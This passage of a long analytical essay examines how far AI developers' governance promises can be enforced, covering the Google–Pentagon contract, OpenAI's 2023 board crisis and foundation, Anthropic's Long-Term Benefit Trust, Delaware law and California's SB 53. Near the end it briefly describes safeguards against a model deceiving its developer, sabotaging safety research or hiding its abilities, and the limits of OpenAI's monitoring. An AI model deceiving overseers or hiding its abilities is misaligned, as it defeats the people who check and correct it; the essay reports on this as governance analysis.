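Time limits are especially awkward for promises about governance because a claim can go from too early to too late within a few years. OpenAI changed in stages, setting up a profit-making subsidiary in 2019 and then accepting larger investments from Microsoft, so a donor could always wait to see whether the next stage would be worse. The court found the harm claimed by Ben & Jerry's directors too speculative in 2022, and when the directors worried in 2024 that the spin-off would weaken the board, Unilever replied that it was too early to complain.

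Duties with fixed dates reduce this risk. If a contract requires an ethics board to meet and publish a report every March, the claimant knows by April whether the company has broken it, and each missed year can be a new breach. If the company promised only to keep a suitable board, both sides could argue for years about when the breach began.

Musk's motives complicated the case because he also owned xAI, a competitor. A competitor may be one of the few parties with enough money and determination to sue a leading AI company, but people will suspect that it wants to slow the company down. A charity or university with a written right to sue would be a more credible claimant, if someone also funded its legal costs.

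### Promises that a takeover regulator supervises

In Britain, a company that bids for another can make a promise that a regulator will enforce. The Takeover Panel, which supervises bids for public companies, introduced these "post-offer undertakings" in January 2015. Five years earlier, the American food company Kraft had said during its bid for Cadbury that it expected to keep a factory near Bristol open, then confirmed within days of winning that the factory would close. The Panel publicly criticised Kraft, but the factory still closed. When Pfizer made promises about British jobs and research while trying to buy AstraZeneca in 2014, politicians worried that it too might not keep its word.

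The Panel's rules now distinguish between a statement of intention, which a bidder must hold honestly and on reasonable grounds when it makes it, and an undertaking, which the bidder must carry out. An undertaking must be precise enough for an outsider to assess and last for a stated period. The bidder reports its progress to the Panel, which can require an independent supervisor to check it and can ask a court to enforce the undertaking. A bidder can abandon an undertaking only if an exception it stated at the start applies or the Panel agrees.

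These rules avoid the controlled-subsidiary problem because the buyer does not gain control of the Panel when the sale closes. When the Japanese investor SoftBank bought the chip designer Arm in 2016, it undertook to keep Arm's headquarters in Cambridge and to at least double its British workforce within five years. The promises were clear, and the company could check the second by counting its employees. The undertaking expired in September 2021, so it no longer protected jobs when Arm announced the following March that it would cut up to 15% of its staff worldwide. Arm had its own reasons for the cuts, including the collapse of its planned sale to Nvidia.

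DeepMind's sale fell outside this system. DeepMind was a private company whose shares had never traded on a stock exchange, and the Takeover Code covers private companies only in a few special cases. Google also bought it a year before the undertakings existed. Even if the rules had applied, the promise would have been voluntary, because the Panel does not require bidders to make one.

An undertaking such as "Google will not supply DeepMind's technology to any armed force before 2034" would probably have been precise enough for the Panel to supervise, but one that required Google to develop AGI responsibly would have been too vague. Because the Panel's staff specialise in takeovers, they would probably have needed an outside AI expert to trace which Google products used DeepMind's work.

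### The wording of the Pentagon agreement

Google's 2026 agreement with the Pentagon shows how much a contract's effect depends on a few words. According to press reports, the parties called the AI system "not intended for" two uses and added that it "should not be used for" them. One is mass surveillance inside the United States, and the other is any autonomous weapon that people do not oversee and control to an "appropriate" degree. Under the agreement, Google reportedly has no right to control or veto the government's lawful operational decisions, and it reportedly agreed to help adjust its safety filters when the government asks.

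The table sets this wording beside what a real prohibition might contain. The right-hand column is an invented example.

| Question | Reported agreement | A real prohibition |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a duty? | The system "should not be used for" certain purposes | "The Department shall not use the system, or let anyone else use it, for the following purposes" |
| What counts as enough human control? | "Appropriate" oversight, with no known definition | A named officer approves each target before the weapon fires, and the system records the approval |
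| How would Google learn of a breach? | No known right to inspect | An auditor with security clearance examines the usage records every three months |
| Who settles a dispute? | No known outside referee | A reviewer whom both sides chose in advance, within 30 days |
| What can Google do about a breach? | It cannot veto lawful operations | It can suspend the use in question and end the contract if the breach continues |

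The first row matters because lawyers usually write "shall not" or "must not" for a duty. A court could read "should not" as a duty if the rest of the contract supported that, but the Pentagon could argue that it only records what the parties expect. "Not intended for" strengthens that argument because it sounds like advice on a product label.

Denying Google a veto weakens the clause further. Suppose the Pentagon used Gemini to choose targets and claimed that its oversight was appropriate. If Google objected, the Pentagon could reply that choosing targets is an operational decision and that no law prohibits this use. Google would have no agreed right to stop it. The promise would therefore restrict the Pentagon mainly where the law already did.

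Google could try to sue for breach, but it would have trouble proving a financial loss, or proving the breach itself without records of what happened on a classified network. Companies with contract claims against the US government can generally seek money, but not an order that makes the government stop. The right to suspend the service would therefore be more useful to Google than the right to sue, but the reported wording seems to remove most of the right to suspend.

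The Pentagon has a serious reason to refuse Google a veto. A commander can't have a supplier switch off a system in the middle of an operation because its lawyers object to a target, and elected governments, unlike Google, answer to voters for how they use force. But a contract can still leave Google some control. Google could agree not to interrupt an operation in progress, while keeping the right to inspect the records afterwards and to refuse future use if the auditor found a breach. The government could keep the auditor's report secret and still let a congressional committee see it.

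Google may not have been able to get all of this, since the Pentagon had just punished Anthropic for insisting on limits. An audit right alone would have been a smaller request, because it would not have let Google stop anything. Google could at least have found out whether the Pentagon was doing what both had agreed it should not do.

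## What boards, trusts and charters can enforce

An audit right would help Google only if someone at the company could act on what the auditor found. A board of directors normally supervises managers. Some AI companies have also set up trusts and committees, or written a public purpose into their charters, so that directors have to consider more than profit.

### What an oversight body needs

To hold managers to a promise, an oversight body needs five things:

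- the power to appoint and remove the people who run the company, or the directors who supervise them;
- access to information that managers haven't selected for it;
- money and advisers that managers can't take away;
- protection against closure by the company it oversees;
- members who will use their powers even when that is costly.

A body that lacks one of these may get little use from the others. DeepMind's health panel, for example, could speak freely but had no vote. The 3-3-3 board that DeepMind's founders wanted would have had votes but no guaranteed protection from DeepMind's parent company.

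The table scores four bodies. Turner designed the one in the last column for Google, which never adopted it.

| Requirement | OpenAI's board, November 2023 | OpenAI Foundation since October 2025 | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Turner's review body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointing and removing | Strong: it could dismiss the chief executive | Strong: it chooses every company director | Strong on paper: it chooses four of seven directors | None |
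| Information | Weak: it relied on the chief executive | Good rights of access, with little public evidence of their use | Advance notice of some major actions; otherwise unclear | Good: it sees contracts and the customer's legal analysis |
| Money and advisers | Weak: part-time directors | Mixed: the Foundation is rich, but its safety committee began without staff | Unclear | Weak: nearly all members are company staff |
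| Protection from closure | Strong in law, weak in practice | Strong: two attorneys general must get notice of changes | Moderate: founders and employees can together overrule it | Moderate: staff get 30 days' notice |
| Members who will act | Yes, but they gave way within days | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

### OpenAI's board in November 2023

In 2023 OpenAI was a non-profit that controlled a for-profit subsidiary. The directors' duty was to the non-profit's mission, and they chose their own successors. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to the business but had no seat on the board. On 17 November four of the six directors dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The other two directors were Altman and Brockman, who lost his position as chair and resigned from the company that day.

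The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but he was back as chief executive four days later. Stokel-Walker (2026) recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* that employees revolted, investors applied heavy pressure, and most of the directors who had removed Altman left the board. Microsoft had offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who followed him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, signed a letter threatening to accept. If the directors had held out, there might have been very little left of OpenAI.

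Many employees also had money at stake, because they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. Others may have signed out of loyalty to Altman or anger at the board, which never gave them an example of what he had concealed. It is hard to tell how much each motive mattered.

The directors had little information of their own. Helen Toner, one of the four, later said that the board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter and that Altman had not told it he owned OpenAI's start-up fund. A board with so little independent information may be unable to prove its case against a chief executive to anyone else, even if it is right to distrust him or her.

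An independent review by the law firm WilmerHale found that the board dismissed Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety. It concluded that the directors had acted within their authority but that Altman's conduct had not required them to remove him. It also found that they had acted quickly, without a full inquiry or warning to the people most affected.

The board may have lost partly because it carried out the dismissal badly. With a documented case, a permanent successor and a clear message to staff, the directors might have kept enough employees to win. But Microsoft would still have had the money to hire the whole staff and a licence to use OpenAI's technology, so employees could still have threatened to leave without giving up their work. A board with the same powers would have been much stronger at a company whose staff had nowhere comparable to go.

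The directors didn't lose everything. Altman accepted the independent review and stayed off the board until it ended in March 2024.

### The OpenAI Foundation and its safety committee

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26% stake and the right to appoint and remove all of the company's directors. Under a memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general, the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order changes to the company's safety measures and halt the release of a model even if it meets the company's own safety thresholds.

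The power to delay a model is more practical than the power to dismiss a chief executive. If the committee delays one model for a month, employees don't have to choose between the committee and their leader, so they have much less reason to leave.

A launch goes ahead unless the committee intervenes, though. As Stokel-Walker explains, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses each model under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and recommends safeguards, but Altman or a designated alternative decides whether the model is safe enough to release. When the new structure began, the committee consisted of four part-time volunteers with no permanent staff. To stop a launch, they would have had to find a flaw in a large technical team's work within weeks, probably using information from that same team. If OpenAI instead needed the committee's written approval before releasing its most dangerous models,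 a committee short of time or information could delay the release by withholding approval.

The two boards also overlap. In October 2025, eight of the Foundation's nine directors also sat on the company's board, so replacing that board would have required most of the Foundation's directors to remove themselves. The exception was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who chairs the safety committee. The committee's other three members sat on both boards.

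Company directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding safety and security questions. That rule would help anyone who challenged a decision in court, but directors would still know what a delay would cost. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker that with so many shared directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The Foundation also has a financial interest. Its stake was worth about $130 billion at the time of the restructuring, so a delay that cut the company's value by 2% would have cost the Foundation about $2.6 billion on paper.

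The advantage of sharing directors is that they see what happens inside the company. A fully separate board would be more independent but might know less. OpenAI has found a reasonable compromise for one director, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and former Anthropic trustee. He joined the Foundation's board in September 2026 and attends the company's board as a non-voting observer, which gives him access to the discussion without a company director's duties to shareholders.

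It isn't publicly known whether the committee used its power to halt a release in 2026. OpenAI paused GPT-6 Astra that summer, reportedly because the model had triggered safety protocols. Managers can apply those protocols themselves, so the pause is not evidence that the committee stepped in. A year without a halt wouldn't prove that the committee was idle either, since managers may fix a problem because they expect the committee to object. OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing how many models the committee reviewed each year and how often it asked for changes but, as Aprill points out, the company doesn't have to disclose much.

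### How Anthropic's trust works

The trust has power over Anthropic through a single special share, Class T, which lets the trustees elect and remove four of the company's seven directors. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, this power was to grow in stages as time passed and the company raised money. The trustees elect their own successors.

In October 2026, four of the five trustee seats were filled. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and chairs the trust; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust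 looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That seems fair, because these trustees are well qualified to judge whether a chief executive is honest or a company is well run, but would probably need outside experts to judge whether a safety test was any good.

Anthropic states in its securities filing that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). They influence the company by choosing directors, who supervise the executives, and by giving advice. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule requiring the board to decide whether to release a dangerous model. Frazier called the reliance on five people "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", and noted that the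 founders had helped to choose the first trustees.

The Responsible Scaling Policy gives the trust a more direct role, because both the trustees and the board must approve some Risk Reports. But the board only has to consult the trustees before changing the policy. The board could therefore remove the approval rule over the trustees' objections, and the trustees' main remedy would be to replace their directors.

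#### The missing majority

When Anthropic's board dropped the promise to pause in February 2026, directors appointed by the trust were not yet a majority, so the trustees could not have relied on them to block the change. According to Anthropic, these directors became a majority in April, when Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined the board. There is no public sign that the trustees opposed the change, so a majority might have made no difference.

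The trust soon lost that majority when Jay Kreps, another director it had appointed, resigned in May. The trustees had not filled his seat by early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026). This left three directors chosen by the trust and three by shareholders. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. By then the trust had held an actual majority for less than two months in its three-year history.

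The trustees could have restored their majority at any time, but they left the deciding seat empty for at least four months while the company prepared to sell shares to the public. They did not make full use of their power, though they may have been searching carefully for someone with the right experience and no ties to a competitor. Such people are hard to find in an industry where so many companies do business with one another. A deadline for filling vacancies, after which the remaining trustees had to appoint a temporary director, would have prevented the delay.

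#### What the securities filing disclosed

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October before selling shares to the public, sets out five classes of stock.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Share in profits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | General matters, with at most 49.9% of the vote | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few specified matters | No |
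| F | A company owned by the seven founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the vote | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The trust | Four of the seven directors | No |

The founders' share lets them choose the three directors whom the trust does not choose. Anthropic warned investors that buyers of Class A shares will usually be unable to change the result of a shareholder vote. The founders keep this control even if they sell or give away most of their stock, and they have each pledged to give away 80%.

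The founders' control has limits, as Lichtenberg explains. The Class F share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have belonged to their joint company for 90 days. If most of them can't agree on how to vote it, its votes follow those of the Class A holders, so a serious split among the founders could let investors decide. The trust's share never expires, so the trustees will matter most after the founders have gone, when nobody else at the top of the company may feel personally bound by its original purpose.

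#### Who can change the trust

The trust agreement, which contains the trustees' detailed powers, was still unpublished in early October. The company's charter at that time didn't let shareholders convert the trust's share into ordinary stock without the trust's consent, so loops reasoned that any way of dismantling the trust must be in the agreement. Anthropic had included such a way from the beginning, a failsafe under which large enough supermajorities of shareholders could change the trust even if the trustees objected.

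The secrecy has made it hard to tell what the trust can do. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, describes the trust as able to block important decisions, but loops found only a right in the charter to advance notice of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. That notice would give the trustees time to act through their directors. The two accounts are compatible if the agreement grants more than the charter does, or if the Journal meant that the trust could block decisions through the board.

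Mowshowitz concludes from the October filing that Anthropic's founders and employees can together overrule the trust. If so, Anthropic's employees might have an option in a crisis that OpenAI's lacked. OpenAI's employees had to threaten to leave, but if the trust's directors dismissed Amodei and most of the staff objected, the staff might be able to join the founders and overrule the trustees by a vote. How easily they could do so depends on the majority they need and on which of the trust's powers the vote applies to.

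There is a good case for such a vote, because four or five trustees who elect their own successors answer to almost nobody and could make a terrible mistake. But employees hold shares whose value depends on the company's growth, and the founders include the managers the trust is supposed to oversee. An outside body, such as a court or a charity regulator, would be a better check on the trustees because it would have nothing to gain from a particular model launch.

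### What Delaware law lets shareholders enforce

Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit arm are both Delaware public benefit corporations. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the specific public benefit stated in the company's charter. Anthropic's stated benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity gains from it in the long term.

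The law mainly protects directors who want to put the public first. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. Musk offered far more than Twitter's advisers thought the company was worth, so its directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they thought he was the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed the harm to the public against the price.

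The law does much less to make unwilling directors act. Only shareholders can sue over a failure to balance these interests, and together they must own at least 2% of the company's shares. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough when that is less than 2%.

This difference is large for an AI company. OpenAI was worth about $500 billion when it restructured, so a 2% holding would have cost $10 billion. Few shareholders besides the Foundation and the largest investors could have met that threshold, and most of the investors had just agreed to a structure that let them earn more. When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, its threshold fell to $2 million. Listing made the company's public purpose easier to enforce in this respect, because a charity, a rich individual or a group of former employees can now buy enough shares to bring a claim.

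Such a lawsuit is still very hard to win. Directors meet their duty if their decision was informed and disinterested, and if some people of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. The law doesn't specify how much weight each interest should get. If the directors read a long report on a model's dangers, discussed it and released the model, a court would almost certainly accept their decision, even if the model later caused serious harm. A claim would have a better chance if the directors had never discussed the public benefit, or if they had a personal interest in the launch. Even then, directors without a conflict of interest would seldom have to pay damages. Plaintiffs would usually sue to get a court order or the internal documents disclosed during the case.

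People who are not shareholders have no right to sue, even those whose interests the directors must consider. Under Delaware's statute, directors owe no duty to anyone merely because they have an interest in the public benefit. The company must tell its shareholders at least every two years how it has promoted that benefit, but it doesn't have to publish the statement or hire an outside assessor unless its charter requires it. Experts told Ortutay that Anthropic's filing gives the company wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. A lawsuit would be easier if Anthropic's charter named something a court could check, such as a minimum share of spending that must go to safety research.

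A Delaware company can also stop being a public benefit corporation. Since 2020 this has required only board approval and a simple majority of the voting shares, unless the charter requires more. Anthropic's founders could carry the shareholder vote on their own, but the board would have to approve the proposal first. If the trust had filled all the board seats it controls, the directors it chose could block the proposal. xAI, which had no comparable trust, gave up the same status in Nevada without announcing it. The trust may therefore protect Anthropic's legal purpose more than that purpose constrains the company's directors.

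### The argument from "amoral drift"

All these structures could be sound when a company creates them but weaken as it grows. In 2017 the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales used the term "amoral drift" for one way this happens. Suppose a buyer plans to make a clean company more profitable by letting it pollute, and offers shareholders a high price. Each small shareholder may dislike the plan but sell anyway, because a single refusal would not stop the deal. The company ends up with an owner whose conduct most former shareholders would have opposed.

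*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, published in the Harvard Law Review in 2025, applied the idea to AI companies and argued that the structures of OpenAI and Anthropic may not hold against the investors and employees they depend on. An AI developer needs vast amounts of money and a small number of very skilled people. Investors can make their next payment conditional on better terms, and employees can leave if the board threatens the value of their shares. Each concession can make the next harder to refuse, even if none of them amounts to abandoning the mission.

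OpenAI set up a profit-making subsidiary in 2019 but limited what investors could earn. The only time its board tried to remove the chief executive, staff and investors defeated the attempt. In 2025, a restructuring then removed the limits on investors' earnings, and the clause that would have kept AGI out of Microsoft's licence lost most of its effect.

Anthropic's defenders can answer that it has learned from OpenAI. A hostile buyer can't take control of Anthropic by offering a high price, because the founders hold most of the general votes and the trust chooses most of the board. Amazon and Google mainly hold shares without votes. This is a strong answer to the takeover problem that Hart and Zingales described, but Anthropic faces pressure from its spending commitments as well as from investors. Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. That is about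 twelve years of sales at the rate of the third quarter of 2026, when revenue was $16.8 billion. Revenue was growing by 45% in three months, which makes the figure less alarming, but Anthropic has to keep growing to pay these bills no matter who controls its votes.

Anthropic has acted against its commercial interests, but this does not show that the trust or the charter works. It refused the Pentagon's terms in early 2026, although the refusal endangered its business, and it delayed its next model that November. Before the delay, Mowshowitz had read the October filing to mean that Anthropic would not slow down on its own. The founders may have wanted to make both decisions anyway, and nobody has reported that the trustees or their directors insisted. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test will come when the public benefit "becomes costly".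 To test the trust and the charter, the founders would also have to be unwilling to pursue that benefit.

Outsiders can sometimes make a developer reverse a retreat from its governance commitments. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have left its non-profit mostly to hand out grants, with little control over the business. The attorneys general of California and Delaware made OpenAI keep the non-profit in control. Aprill considers the result stronger than the earlier proposals, although it let investors earn unlimited profits. The attorneys general had this power because OpenAI was a charity. Anthropic never was, so no attorney general has the same power over it.

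A company may also weaken a promise because it has learned that the promise was bad, as Karnofsky argues about Anthropic's pause commitment. Outsiders can partly test this by looking at the whole series of changes. A company that is learning should make some changes that slow it down or lose it money, while one that is drifting should make changes that nearly all save time or money. Anthropic's record is mixed. The new Risk Reports take work and expose the company to criticism, and the trustees gained the right to request outside reviews, but the promise Anthropic removed was by far the most expensive one.

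The founders' control could slow the drift as long as they care more about the mission than the share price. It also makes Anthropic depend on them, much as DeepMind's safeguards came to depend on Hassabis.

### Turner's review body for Google

Turner tried to design a body that Google might accept even though its managers did not want to give up control. The design is part of the 25-page proposal that Hassabis passed to policy staff in 2026. Turner later published a version that any AI company could use, titled *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*.

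The framework sets two standards for sales to armed forces, police and intelligence agencies. A person must exercise appropriate control over each decision to use force, and customers may not use the company's AI to profile people in bulk who are not already specific subjects of an investigation. If a customer demands "all lawful use", the company must see the legal memoranda that explain why the intended uses are lawful. It must decline uses that fail its standards.

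The company's chief scientist would appoint seven people to review the contracts: four from the company's AI research division, two from the team that sells to governments, and one independent expert. If a contract might breach a standard, they would review it before the company signed. They would have ten business days, with a possible ten-day extension. Contracts for things like translation and logistics could go ahead at once and be checked afterwards.

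The reviewers would issue a finding on a contract but could not block it, and the chief executive could overrule the finding. If most reviewers stood by the finding, the chief executive's decision would be counted as an override in a yearly report to all the staff who work on the company's AI. Managers would have to give those staff 30 days' notice before changing the body's mandate or structure, and disclose any unresolved findings of non-compliance.

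Google's earlier safeguards show why the notice rule matters. The ethics board promised in 2014 seems to have ended without an announcement, and Google split up its Responsible Innovation team while leaving the principles it enforced unchanged. Under Turner's rules, managers could still have closed either body, but they would have had to tell thousands of employees first and admit which warnings they had ignored. In the inequality G > p × (L + R), the design raises p, the chance of detection, but leaves the legal cost L at zero. Deterrence then depends on R, the trust and business that the company would lose. That loss would have been high in 2018, when Google's employees could force it to drop a contract. By 2026, Google had kept the Pentagon agreement despite a letter signed by hundreds of employees.

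The framework would not have stopped that agreement even if Google had adopted it in March 2026. The reviewers would very probably have found that the draft failed both standards, since Google reportedly got no binding limits and no right to veto lawful operations, but Pichai could have signed anyway. Employees would have read up to a year later that managers had overruled the reviewers once. The framework requires a count of overrides, so the report might not have named the contract. Turner accepts that the Pentagon would have refused these terms. Google would then have had to choose between walking away and overruling its own reviewers on the record.

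Other parts of the design favour the company. The reviewers' discussions would be legally privileged, so a person suing Google could not normally obtain them, while Google could release the parts that helped its defence. Privilege might encourage reviewers to speak frankly, and it gave Google's lawyers a reason to support the plan, but it would also hide the reasons for a decision from the people most likely to challenge it. Turner's plan let a large majority of the reviewers take their concerns to Alphabet's board, but he expected to give up that right in negotiations. Without it, nobody above the chief executive would have had to be told about an override.

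Relying on the chief scientist was also risky. Turner had Jeff Dean in mind, but Dean left Google in August. The framework provides for this by passing the role to the body's chair, which would have kept the arrangement going for a time. A company could still gradually fill the body's seats with people who rarely object. That would not trigger the 30-day notice, which covers only changes to the mandate. Publishing new members' names, their reasons for joining and any bonuses tied to government sales would at least have let staff see the membership changing in this way.

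## What regulators and statutes can enforce

Under Turner's framework, nobody outside Google could have made the company act on the reviewers' findings. A public official is harder to ignore, because a company can't dismiss an attorney general or pay one to drop a claim. Officials can act on AI developers' promises through charity law, through statutes that make a company follow its own safety framework, and through consumer protection law.

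### OpenAI's agreements with California and Delaware

The people a charity is meant to help often can't sue it, so the state's attorney general acts for them. In OpenAI's case those people are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Two attorneys general therefore represented the public when OpenAI restructured in October 2025: Kathy Jennings of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and Rob Bonta of California, where it operates.

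Both attorneys general agreed not to object to OpenAI's restructuring in return for commitments. Those Bonta obtained are in the California Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed on behalf of its non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation. The table lists the duties that are easiest to apply.

| Subject | What OpenAI agreed to do | Can the public check? |
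|---|---|---|
| Control of the company | Give Bonta 21 days' written notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control, a new mission, weaker rights to appoint directors, or a headquarters outside California | Only if someone discloses the notice |
| Safety committee | Give advance notice of any material change to its authority, with no set number of days | Only if someone discloses the notice |
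| Meetings | Make members of a Foundation board committee available twice a year, and senior company staff every quarter | No |
| Public reporting | Publish a report at least once a year on progress towards the mission | Yes |
| Separate boards | Within a year, have at least one more Foundation director who isn't on the company's board | Yes |
| Outside experts | Pay the reasonable costs of experts whom Bonta hires to review a change that requires 21 days' notice | No |

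The memorandum also called for a contract giving the Foundation's safety committee "an effective approval right" over the company's safety decisions. This right may be stronger than the committee's power to halt a release, but the phrase leaves unclear whether every release needs the committee's consent.

The memorandum is very probably binding. Each signatory confirmed that they had authority to bind their side, neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent, and disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. OpenAI also can't replace the person who would sue, whereas Magnum replaced most of the directors of Ben & Jerry's.

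It is less clear what Bonta would win, because the memorandum sets no penalty for a breach and he would have to ask the court for an order. The memorandum also gives him 21 days' notice of major changes but no veto over them. That is long enough for his office to hire experts and prepare a lawsuit under charity law. Bonta agreed not to object to the restructuring on the condition that OpenAI's information was accurate, so he could reopen the matter if OpenAI had misled him. But a judge would be very reluctant to undo the restructuring after investors had relied on it.

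The list of changes that require notice is also short. OpenAI doesn't have to warn Bonta before it weakens its Preparedness Framework, although he could ask about the framework at a quarterly meeting.

Jennings obtained similar commitments as a condition of her statement of no objection, after hiring her own lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to examine the deal. According to her office's announcement, she will receive advance notice of significant changes in governance, but the announcement does not specify how many days.

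The deadline for separating the boards passed in late October 2026. Delaware required at least two Foundation directors, including the chair of the safety committee, to stay off the company's board. OpenAI appears to have met this requirement when Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board in September, since he only observes the company's meetings. California's version requires at least one "current" Foundation director besides the chair. Christiano counts if "current" means anyone on the Foundation's board at the deadline. If it means someone who was already a director in October 2025, he doesn't count, and one of the original directors had to give up a seat on the company's board.

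### What has happened since the agreements

Bonta and Jennings are not known to have gone to court over these commitments. Critics have urged Bonta to act. In 2026 the Economic Security Project publicised a letter from EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition that questions whether OpenAI is putting its non-profit mission first. The coalition cited evidence from Musk's lawsuit that OpenAI's leaders had judged its governance structure by what they personally stood to gain.

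EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition that opposes the restructuring, also complained to Bonta's office that Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and the director Adam D'Angelo held shares in Cerebras, a company that does business with OpenAI. According to a report carried by ArcaMax, the coalition called this "evidence of self-dealing" and argued that California law required a special approval procedure. Bonta's office has not publicly ruled on these allegations, though it may have raised them at its regular private meetings with OpenAI.

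Charity law could cover more conduct than the memorandum does. In September 2025, Bonta and Jennings told OpenAI's board that its charitable mission required it to deploy AI safely and that their offices would enforce this, according to MLex (2025). On that view, a reckless release could break charity law even if OpenAI had promised nothing about that model. A court would have to decide how reckless a release must be to break the law, with little guidance from the mission's wording.

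None of this applies to Google, Anthropic or xAI, which were never charities.

### How California's SB 53 works

California's SB 53 covers all the largest developers, whatever their legal form. The main duties took effect on 1 January 2026.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained or started to train a frontier model. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

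That figure includes the revenue of parent companies and other affiliates, so a laboratory that earns little still counts as large if its parent earns enough. But including a parent's revenue doesn't require the parent's other businesses to follow the laboratory's framework.

A large developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including danger thresholds, safeguards, outside assessments, the security of model weights and the risks of using models internally. The company chooses the thresholds and decides how strong the safeguards will be.

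By the time it deploys a new frontier model, the company must also publish a report that summarises its risk assessments and explains how far outsiders took part in them. "Deploy" means making the model available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Google would have had difficulty justifying its public release of Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, three weeks before it published a model card, if the model was large enough to count as a frontier model. Google could have argued that the preview was an evaluation, but it had advertised the model as better than competitors' models.

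The company must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. The law doesn't require notice before the change, whereas OpenAI must notify Bonta 21 days before making any of the changes listed in the memorandum.

The law doesn't specify which version of a framework applies during the 30 days a company has to publish a change. A company could make a safeguard optional on 1 March, release a model without it on 2 March and publish the new framework on 31 March. The company would argue that the new version applied on the day of the release. The state could reply that the only version the public could read that day still promised the safeguard, and that leaving it online was misleading.

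SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about whether they comply with their frameworks. The ban doesn't cover statements that were made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. It probably does cover the justification a developer gives for changing its framework. If a company wrote that new research had made a safeguard unnecessary, but internal messages showed that managers only wanted to meet a launch date, the state could argue that the justification was itself a violation.

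Only the attorney general can sue for the law's civil penalties, which depend on how serious the violation is and can't exceed $1 million per violation. The law doesn't specify how to count violations, so a court could treat a missing safeguard as one violation or as one for each model released without it.

SB 53 has two exceptions that matter for military contracts. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and the law doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal agency's contract with a developer. So even if Google had put its old promises about weapons in its safety framework, Bonta couldn't use SB 53 to enforce them unless the military's use was unlawful.

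### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute under SB 53 began within six weeks of the law taking effect. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and treated it as having "High" ability in cybersecurity, the first of its models to receive that rating. OpenAI couldn't show that the model had reached the High threshold, but couldn't rule it out either. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said the rating required safeguards that OpenAI had not put in place.

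The safeguards were meant to stop a model from deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities while OpenAI used it internally. OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, although it called its own wording ambiguous. In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company explained that it had meant to require these safeguards only when High cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work for long periods without a person's help.

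The table sets out the arguments.

| Question | Evidence for the Midas Project | Evidence for OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Did every High cyber rating trigger the safeguards? | OpenAI accepted that its wording could give that impression | OpenAI said it had never meant this and would make the next version clearer |
| Could the model work alone for long periods? | OpenAI had no robust test for this, and US government testers saw the model make progress over tens of hours | OpenAI's substitute tests and internal experts found no such ability |
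| Were the safeguards in place? | OpenAI conceded that its monitoring would not stop harm as it happened | It had monitored internal use for five months and saw little sign of misalignment |

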